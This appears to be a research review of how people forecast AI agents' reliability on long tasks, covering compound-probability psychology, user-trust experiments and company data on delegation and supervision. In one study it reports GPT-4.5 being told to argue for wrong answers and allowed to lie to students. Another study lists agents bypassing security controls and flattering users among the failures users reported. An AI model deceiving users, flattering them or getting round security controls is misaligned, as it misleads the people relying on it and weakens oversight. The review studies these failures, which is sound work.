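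Nilsson and colleagues tested Costello's proposal that random errors cause people to rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. If so, people who gave less consistent answers should have made this mistake more often, but the correlation was close to zero. Other evidence does support the random-error account. When researchers add people's estimates for two single events, then subtract their estimates for "both" and for "at least one", the result averages about zero, as probability theory requires. Random errors would cancel out to give this result, but people would also produce it by taking a weighted average of the two probabilities, if they gave the larger one in "at least one" questions the same extra weight that they give the smaller one in "both" questions.

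Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) propose in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events* that most people start from the less likely event and adjust up or down almost at random, while the other event plays no obvious part. They argue that the results are often good enough. In their example, two boys play football in a friend's garden, and one turns up 20% of the time and the other 85%. If their visits are independent, both are there 17% of the time, so someone who considered only the less reliable boy would be off by three percentage points. The shortcut works here because one event is much less likely than the other, and it would fail badly on a task with 200 equally reliable steps.

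The table shows what each rule gives for an agent that gets 99% of steps right, assuming independent errors and no recovery. The anchoring row assumes people make half the necessary adjustment. Fischhoff's participants made, on average, between 37% and 51% of the adjustment when all three spinners were the same. The noise row assumes people misclassify one instance in ten.

| How a person forecasts success | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
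|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying (the true value here) | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| Anchoring | 95% | 80% | 56% |
| Averaging, or ignoring length | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Noisy judgment | 82% | 58% | 21% |
| Adding the chances of failure | 90% | 50% | 0% |

The forecasts for ten steps are close together, while those for 200 steps range from 0% to 99%, so experiments with two or three events are a poor way to tell the explanations apart. The marble and spinner experiments used no more than 12 events, which makes them a weak basis for estimating how wrong people would be about 200 steps.

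Most people probably don't judge compound probabilities by pure averaging. *The Conjunction Effect* found that people judged combinations of three statements less likely than combinations of two, but they still often rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts, even with incentives and feedback. In *One Too Many?*, people used the number of risk factors in a situation as a cue to how likely a bad outcome was. Many people evidently sense that more chances to fail make failure more likely. Anchoring is consistent with this, because people who anchor still correct for length, but too little.

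### When the errors shrink or cancel

The bias is weakest in people who follow the basic rule and for events that are not very unlikely. When the true chance was 12.5%, Fischhoff's more consistent participants estimated 15% on average. For the most uneven set of spinners (25%, 60% and 84%), their average estimate was slightly too low, at 11%.

Two errors can also offset each other and leave an estimate roughly right. Fischhoff asked participants to imagine playing all 12 of the three-spinner sets and to estimate the chance of winning at least one. The true answer was 46%, and the four groups' average estimates ranged from 35% to 54%. Their own estimates for the separate sets implied an answer between 72% and 84%. They had overestimated the chance of winning each set, then underestimated how quickly those chances add up.

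Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. Ela (2017) notes that young adults tend to overestimate the risk of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once and underestimate it over many occasions. How far off they are after a given number of occasions depends on both errors. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps, its true chance of success on a 50-step task is 61%. A user who thinks the error rate is 5%, and who adjusts only halfway from the one-step success rate to the 50-step rate it implies, would forecast 51%. A user who knew the true error rate and made the same half-adjustment would forecast 80%, which is further from the truth.

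### Rare events in choices from experience

Most of these experiments asked people for a numerical estimate. Users of agents more often have to make a choice, such as whether to delegate a job, based on what happened the last few times. Psychologists call such choices *decisions from experience* because people learn the odds from outcomes instead of being told them.

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, report three laboratory experiments and a field study in which people could overestimate the probability of a rare event while choosing as if it were less likely than it really was. This is partly because, just after a rare event, people tend to think another is less likely, but their choices do not follow the same pattern.

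A user might estimate a 10% chance that an agent will book the wrong hotel night, when the true figure is 5%, and still delegate as if this error never happened. Their survey answer would be too pessimistic, even though their delegation choices would suggest overconfidence. Delegation is a poor guide to users' forecasts because it also reflects how they weigh rare losses.

Underweighting is most relevant to short tasks and to rare accidents such as deleted files. If an agent fails half of its long tasks, anyone who regularly delegates long tasks will see it fail often. Someone who delegates only short tasks can keep treating failure as negligible, and may have little reason to reconsider before trying a long one.

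### From marbles to agents

Participants in these experiments knew the chance of each event, or had watched enough draws to estimate it. Users are seldom told how often an agent gets a step right, and many never think of the job as a series of steps. An employee who asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon may think only of the booked trip, and so have no success rate for each step to anchor on or multiply. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, observe that people tend to judge a compound event by how well it fits a familiar picture or how easily examples come to mind, and don't normally combine the probabilities of its parts.

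When people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a description, a more detailed story can seem more likely. In the best-known example, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The great majority rated her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although everyone in the first group is also in the second. An agent that begins by setting out a sensible 12-step plan might inspire confidence in the same way, even though each step is another chance to fail. This is speculation, since the experiment used descriptions of people.

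In the experiments, the product rule also gave a known right answer. For real agents, the product can be badly wrong. For GPT-5.5 on the 20-task chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, it was 35%, but the model achieved 72.7%. A person who started from the model's success rate on separate tasks and made half of the adjustment that the product rule requires would forecast 65%. That would be a large overestimate judged against the product, but it is much closer to the actual rate than the product is.

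Unlike participants in most of these experiments, users see the outcome of each whole task. But Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people learn much about their own judgment from outcomes like these. To check their 90% forecasts, people would have to group together everything to which they had given 90% and count how often it happened, which hardly anyone does.

The laboratory results apply most directly when somebody delegates many similar jobs and needs all of them to succeed. A travel office that has watched an agent book hundreds of trips may know that 97% go well, much as the Basel students knew what was in their boxes. If trips are independent, the chance that forty in a row all go well is about 30%. A manager who ignored repetition would estimate 97%, and one who anchored on 97% and made half of the necessary adjustment would estimate 63%.

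## Experiments on how people judge an AI system from experience

The most direct test of users' judgment would compare their forecasts of how an agent will do on tasks of several lengths with its actual results. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says it is an open question whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately, and calls for studies that follow users' trust as they gain experience.

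Researchers have instead tested parts of the claim about users by asking people to predict an AI's answers to single questions, decide whether to rely on those answers, or supervise an agent through one task at a time.

### Three ways to overestimate an agent

The earlier agent, which gets each step right 98% of the time, completes 82% of ten-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. A user who forecasts an 80% chance of success on a 100-step task is badly wrong, but we can't tell why from the forecast alone.

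The user may have seen too few results to judge the agent accurately. A user who by chance sees five clean runs has good reason to rate the agent too highly, and may underrate it after seeing several failures instead. Both errors shrink as the user sees more runs.

Another possibility is that the user missed some failures. If the agent books the wrong hotel nights and nobody notices, the user's forecasts will be too high for short tasks as well as long ones, and further unchecked bookings won't correct them.

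Finally, the user may know that the agent completes 82% of short tasks and expect a similar rate for long ones. Only this mistake is a failure to adjust for length. To tell it apart from the others, a researcher would have to collect forecasts for both short and long tasks, vary how many results people see, and control whether they find out about failures.

### Difficulty in place of length

The closest forecasting experiment, in Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), varied task difficulty using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Dreyfuss and Raux defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. An early ChatGPT model solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and did no worse on the problems that people found hard.

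Participants earned money for accurate predictions. For each ten-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, forecasts of success fell by about 6.5 points among the 222 participants predicting a randomly chosen person, and by about 3.2 points among the 911 predicting ChatGPT. Accurate forecasts would have fallen by ten points for a person, because difficulty was defined as the share of people who got the problem wrong, and by roughly zero for ChatGPT. Participants therefore underestimated how much difficulty affected other people's performance and overestimated how much it affected ChatGPT's. Part of the underestimate may come from misjudging which problems were hard, since random errors in those judgments flatten the slope.

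If users treat a long task as a difficult one, they will lower their forecasts of the agent's success. That change would at least be in the right direction, because agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. But a long task may not look difficult. When an agent has to book forty trips, each trip is no harder to book than a single trip would be, so someone who judges by difficulty may see little reason to lower their forecast.

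Another experiment, in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), compared how much time people expected AI assistance to save with how much it saved on easy and difficult tasks. People expected it to save about 69 seconds per task on average. When other participants did the tasks, it saved about 26 seconds on difficult ones and made no measurable difference on easy ones. People overestimated the savings at both levels of difficulty. This is weak evidence about how people judge reliability, because someone can overestimate how much time an AI will save and still judge correctly how often it succeeds.

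### How much people learn from ten results

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 American adults to check grammar, plan one-day trips and answer questions about pictures, ten times each. A simulated assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. In every round, participants chose whether to use its answer, learned the correct one, and stated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

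The researchers compared these forecasts with ideal Bayesian ones. They measured how firmly each participant held their starting belief by asking how far a single success or failure would shift it. Forecasts moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. For example, someone who starts at 80% and gives that belief as much weight as ten observations should forecast 55% after seeing the assistant get three out of ten grammar questions right. If they moved only half as far, they would forecast about 68%.

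That average combines two kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of forecasts did not change at all after a result, while the rest moved by about 95% of the ideal amount. The researchers warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention, because selecting only the forecasts that moved favours large changes. An unchanged forecast could also mean that a participant was tired, rounded the answer, or changed their mind too little to move the slider.

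When people learn slowly, their starting beliefs matter more, and these varied between participants. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation began with forecasts about eight points higher. Two people with clearly different scores could therefore watch the same short run and expect quite different things of the agent, just as the forecast for a 100-step task in the earlier calculation depended mostly on the prior. Slow learning can also work against the agent, because someone who starts out sceptical of a 90% reliable assistant will go on underrating it.

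Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used bids to measure how reliable people believed an AI tool to be. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The rules made it best for participants to bid what they thought using the tool was worth, so someone who expected success 80% of the time and was indifferent to risk should have bid $0.40.

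The table compares the average bids with those of an ideal forecaster who starts with a uniform prior, as in the earlier example of five clean runs.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Ideal forecast of success | Ideal bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | $0.42 | $0.27 |
| 3 | 67% | $0.33 | $0.24 |
| 5 | 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but the average bid fell by only six cents when the ideal bid fell by 17. Even when the tool had succeeded nine times out of ten, people bid only what a 54% chance of success would justify. Distrust of the tool may explain the low bids, but participants also had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability. Cautious people also bid less when they might lose money. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond weakly to error rates than that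 they underrate AI.

These bids might also show how people judge longer tasks. The diagrams ranged from short chains of boxes to larger ones with forks and loops, and participants expected the complex ones to take more attempts. The paper does not report how bids changed with complexity, but the data are public. Comparing the bids with the tool's success on each diagram would come close to testing those judgments directly, on a small scale.

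### When nobody points out the failures

In the experiments with scripted assistants and diagrams, participants always found out when the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when participants don't find out. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, right or wrong. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

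One group of 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and another group of 128 never did. The table gives the share who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation:

| How often the model had been right | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 90% |
| Half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never | 61% | 89% |

When students got feedback, they relied more on the model that had been right, but without feedback they trusted a model that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had never been wrong. The percentages are high partly because the researchers chose a final question that each student felt unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

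A third experiment removed that weakness and randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. This time the model argued against the correct answer that each student was most confident in. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of students if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

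Trust started high, and students lost it mainly when they saw errors. With feedback, the share of disagreeing students persuaded by the model that was always wrong fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. For the model that was always right, the share rose from 80% to 95%. Without feedback, the shares showed no clear change over the four conversations. In another experiment, students trusted AI advisers more than human ones.

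The students without feedback still noticed some errors. They rated the model that was always right as mistaken less often than the others, but they couldn't tell the model that was right half the time from the one that was never right. Their ratings also made no difference to whom they believed in the final conversation.

GPT-4.5 was trying to persuade people and was allowed to lie. Agents don't normally behave this way, so the numbers may overstate how easily users are misled. The comparison between students with and without feedback is more useful, because users of agents often get no feedback either. The employee going to Lisbon, for example, gets none on the hotel until the night of arrival. Task length doesn't cause this misplaced confidence, and asking for a forecast about a longer task would only have shown it again.

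### From one kind of task to another

A user can apply an impression of an agent from short tasks to long ones only if the tasks seem related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them its response to another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 participant responses across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly picked pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

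The study's best-known conclusion is that people become overconfident about the largest models after short interactions. The researchers trained a program to predict how people would revise their estimates of a model, then used the predictions to work out which questions people would give to different models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the chosen questions, because people who had seen them answer some questions expected too much of them on other questions. For example, somebody who sees a model solve advanced calculus may wrongly assume that it can also do simpler calculus. The conclusion applies to models from 2024 and earlier, and it relies on predictions of people's beliefs, so it doesn't measure how often real users overestimated a system.

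In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. If people group abilities by subject, this result is consistent with the many pairs of questions that left estimates unchanged. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see mathematics as related to physics but largely separate from literature.

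Biswas and colleagues also found some carry-over in their three-task experiment. A participant who finished one task with a forecast ten points higher began the next with a forecast about three points higher. The researchers treat any carry-over as a mistake, because the tasks were unrelated and the assistant's accuracy differed between them. This seems too strict, since participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant and could reasonably have inferred something about its general quality from its success at one task. Optimistic people may also have given higher forecasts throughout, although the analysis tried to allow for this.

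More experience doesn't necessarily correct an impression that is too general. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. But after all 60 results, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

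A short job and a longer version of it presumably look more alike than mathematics and physics. If so, users will readily apply what they learned from one booking to a request for forty. These experiments did not test whether users also lower their forecasts to account for the greater number of chances for error in forty bookings.

### Distrust after visible errors

Much of the older research found that people trust algorithms too little after seeing them fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. According to Anthis and colleagues, people abandon fairly simple tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judge them more harshly than a human adviser who errs. Anthis and colleagues also cite studies in which people preferred algorithms to human judgment, so aversion is not a general rule.

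How strange an error looks can matter as much as how harmful it is. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some saw understandable mistakes and others saw odd ones, although parents had rated both kinds of answers equally useless. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one would be an understandable mistake, while a recommendation for baby food would be an odd one.

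Belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the odd mistakes than after the understandable ones. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot, Dewey, and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen odd mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. A few odd mistakes had put people off Dewey even though most of its answers were highly useful.

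An agent can easily make errors of this kind. One that struggles with a pop-up calendar may still be able to repair complicated software, but someone who watches it click the wrong date five times may never ask it to. That user would probably underestimate it on long tasks too. The general claim that users overestimate agents therefore needs an exception for people whose first experience was an embarrassing failure.

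However, the evidence doesn't support a strong aversion in every setting. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, average bids were $0.23 when the errors were on simple diagrams and $0.25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more. In a follow-up analysis, only people who rarely read or watched anything about AI seemed to react more strongly to errors on simple diagrams. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues revised their beliefs about a language model more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model still persuaded many students who knew it had been wrong four times in a row.

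This is probably partly because some errors are easier to see than others. A parent can see at once that baby food is the wrong subject, but the flaws in a fluent argument for the wrong answer to a physics question are hard to spot. Users may therefore judge an agent too harshly for an obvious slip and too leniently for a plausible mistake that does more damage.

### Experiments and surveys with agents

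*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied tasks with several steps rather than single answers. Its 248 participants used an AI agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied how much participants took part in the planning and in the execution.

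Taking part let people repair poor plans and correct errors during execution, which could improve the results, but it did not make their trust better match whether the assistant had done the task correctly. It also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their own decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. The research on Linda and detailed stories gives reason to expect this effect, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. To do that, researchers would have to compare people who see the plan with people who see only the result, with the assistant doing exactly the same thing for both. They would also have to vary the number of steps to find out whether longer plans inspire too much confidence.

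In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users short scenarios, based on Reddit posts, in which an agent did something its user hadn't wanted. Each participant judged five of the 23 types of failure. The types they considered most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice. Of the 16 participants asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but only five of the 17 asked about agents bypassing security controls had experienced that.

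These figures can't measure how often agents bypass security, because people can report only the cases they found out about. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did participants who only thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people who find a failure easy to notice may simply be more likely to report having experienced it.

Before reading the scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. The number of people who mentioned a type of failure was unrelated to the number who, after reading an example, said they had experienced it. If users base forecasts on the failures that come to mind, they may leave out many they have experienced. But the question asked for only one incident, so the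 answers are little evidence of how many each person could have remembered.

### What each experiment could detect

The experiments differ in which mistakes their designs could reveal. In the table, "partly" means that the experiment is relevant to a cause but does not separate it from other causes.

| Experiment | Too few observations | Unseen failures | Failure to adjust for length |
|---|---|---|---|
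| Dreyfuss and Raux, mathematics | Yes, forecasts before and after one result | No, participants saw results | No, but it tested adjustment for difficulty |
| Biswas and colleagues | Yes, forecasts after each of ten results | No, feedback every time | No |
| Anthis and colleagues | Partly, bids after ten results | No, participants saw every error | Possibly, if someone analyses bids by diagram |
| Vafa and colleagues | Partly, beliefs after one answer | No | No |
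| Jones and colleagues | Partly, reliance after four conversations | Yes, with and without feedback | No |
| He and colleagues | No | Partly, participants could trust a faulty result | No |
| Mittal and colleagues | No | Partly, through users' own reports | No |

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants said how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Also asking how likely it was to be right ten times in a row would fill much of the last column. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the answer is 35%. Someone who forecast 90% for both would be ignoring length, while someone who forecast 60% and then 1% would be adjusting for length but underestimating the assistant's accuracy on a single answer. Withholding the correct answers from half of the participants would show how much unseen failures add to the error in their forecasts. Researchers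 would still need to run a similar experiment with a real agent, because its chance of finishing a long task depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes.

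## Observations of agents and their users at work

OpenAI's researchers give real work to coding agents every day, and the company estimates how often the agents finish it. These estimates are evidence of how reliable agents are outside benchmarks. Other firms have published data on how long people let agents run and how often they step in. This data may give some idea of how reliable users think agents are, though people can have many reasons for supervising an agent closely.

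### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for longer tasks:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
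| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of researchers' sessions, with estimated human time as a stand-in for difficulty. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably makes agents look better, because a task with a clear outcome, such as writing a program that passes its tests, is often easier for an agent than one whose result is hard to judge. The November comparison uses an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

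The figures also depend on whether researchers intervened. If one did, the task no longer counted as an unaided success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as failing 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind, but OpenAI estimated that they completed 25% without help. The other 75% can include tasks that succeeded after a single correction. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so total successes on tasks of that length were more than double the unaided ones.

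Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed unaided doubled in one band and almost tripled in the other. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Such a change could raise the success rate by itself, because agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from none of the tasks to 39% would raise the overall success rate from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. This is only an illustration, because those rates cover tasks of all lengths, but monitoring did grow as a use of agents between January and August.

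The mix of tasks may also have become harder. The September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If they gave agents harder work as the agents improved, the trend would understate the improvement. Whether the agents improved or the mix of tasks changed matters less to the researchers themselves, because someone who learns which tasks not to delegate will see more of the delegated ones succeed even if the agent has not changed.

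Choosing what to delegate also affects how steeply success appears to fall with task length. Under a constant hazard rate, 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks would become 21% (0.46²) on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents managed 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the agents managed 13%. METR's benchmark data would also suggest success rates above the constant-hazard figures, but by less. Matching OpenAI's results requires a Weibull shape value k of about 0.45, compared with around 0.6 for most models on the benchmark. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers delegate long tasks only when they look promising. If so, the 35% figure is too high for long tasks picked at random.

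Other companies measure different things. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Since an agent can lead a task and still need correcting, the 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, concludes that AI is automating some parts of Google's research, that humans remain involved, and that the work as a whole has not sped up significantly.

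### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

OpenAI's figures appear to conflict with METR's finding that the best public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate how long a task an agent can do in practice. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at each company. For comparison, Naam converted the models' scores on the ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

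A second comparison gives even larger ratios. It puts the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The 26.7-hour figure is suspicious because it nearly matches the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November at 50% success. In METR's earlier data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that still holds, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to between 4.5 and 7 hours at 80%, which is roughly 20 to 35 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 30 to 45 times his figure for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore plausible as a comparison with METR's measurements, but those of 133 and 177 seem to depend heavily on the conversion.

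The internal horizons need some extrapolation too, at least from the two bands in the table above, where success was nowhere near 80%. To see how much this matters, we can place each band's success rate at the middle of the band (on a logarithmic scale) and draw a curve through the two points:

| Curve | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
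| Logistic | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Weibull | 35 minutes | 2.2 hours | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

The October figures at 80% fall on either side of Naam's 12 minutes, so that estimate looks reasonable. But the gap between benchmark and workplace is much smaller at 50% success, where 27 hours is about 12 times 2.2 hours. Growth at 80% is hard to judge. Naam says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. From March to October, it either rose by about a quarter or tripled, depending on which rough curve is used, and two points are too few to show which is right. The 50% horizon doubled every four to five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The changing mix of tasks affects all of these numbers.

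Even perfect estimates of both horizons would not be directly comparable, partly because METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task. OpenAI's are estimates, and they will be much shorter if they assume a researcher who knows the company's code. If the difference were the factor of five to 18 that Kwa and colleagues found between outside contractors and maintainers, a 12-minute job for an OpenAI researcher would take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to between two and seven. OpenAI's September report doesn't specify whose working speed the estimates assume, so this correction could be anything from zero to very large.

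The 80% threshold also makes the internal figures sensitive to interventions unrelated to task length. If researchers step in on more than a fifth of tasks at every length, perhaps because they have changed their minds about what they want, there is no length at which agents complete 80% of tasks unaided. Impossible requests have the same effect. Naam's critics raised that objection, among others, and Naam added a reply to the essay.

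Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what someone can delegate, although the ratios don't measure how much the benchmark overstates this. Benchmarks also need tasks that a program can score, which favours neat problems over messy ones. METR (2026) gave a similar warning in July about tests in which agents try to improve the training of AI models. It thought agents might well solve "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to contribute to highly optimised frontier systems. At OpenAI in October, agents finished 35% of day-long tasks unaided, whereas a manager who had heard of a 27-hour horizon might have expected at least even odds.

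OpenAI's bands refer to the time a person would need for a task, and an agent may finish it in a fraction of that time. The two are easy to confuse, and Fortune (2026) described the September finding on interventions as covering tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to 45 minutes. The rise was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic attributes it partly to users' growing trust and ambition. The longest turns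 became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

These figures support the premise that users mostly see short runs, but they don't prove it, because a task may take many turns. Someone who spends an afternoon repairing a program with Claude Code, stopping every minute to comment, has watched the agent do a long task with a lot of help. They may learn a good deal about the agent's mistakes but very little about how it would have done without the comments.

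More experienced Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, so the agent didn't have to ask before each action. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

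The data have other possible explanations, though that would be a sensible way to supervise long tasks. The comparison is between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Interruptions per turn would also rise if experienced users had longer turns, because there would be more time to interrupt. Many interruptions also aren't responses to errors. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% came from users who had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

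Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that people supervise longer tasks less, because complex tasks contain many more actions. At these rates, people would be involved in 134 actions of a 200-action complex task and about nine actions of a ten-action simple one. Anthropic also notes that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

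Some of the caution comes from the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. A user can therefore avoid a long unattended run without foreseeing its danger.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR had estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the horizon measures how long tasks take humans and turn length measures how long the agent runs. An agent also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so a user who gives it much shorter tasks may be making a good decision. Anthropic's internal data are better evidence for its view,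 although employees of the company that makes the agent are not typical users. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This figure doesn't show how often they check a request before approving it. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, as would someone who clicks "yes" from habit or, like Swain's human checkers, assumes that the work is right. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several plans, reporting that it matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. Since then, users on those plans who let the agent act without asking may just not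 have changed the default.

### Short workflows by design

Companies that build agents for their staff or customers often limit how many steps an agent can take alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. Of the 86 survey respondents whose systems were in use or in a pilot, 60 said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. The answer was fewer than five for 47% of them and no more than ten for 68%.

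We would expect this from developers who allow for compounding errors. An agent that is 95% reliable per step gets through four steps without an error 81% of the time and 20 steps 36% of the time. If a person checks the work after every four steps and catches the errors, a mistake spoils at most four steps of work. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a test environment with automatic checks on its work.

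Some teams reported that errors grew with the complexity of the task, which is close to the first premise about users. But interviewees gave several reasons for limiting steps, including the difficulty of the problems, unpredictable planning and slow responses. A team that wants quick answers might stop its agent after four steps even if it believed the next hundred would be free of errors. The 47% figure represents about 28 systems. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and its respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and from events about agents. Pan and colleagues say that their results are not fixed estimates of how common these practices are.

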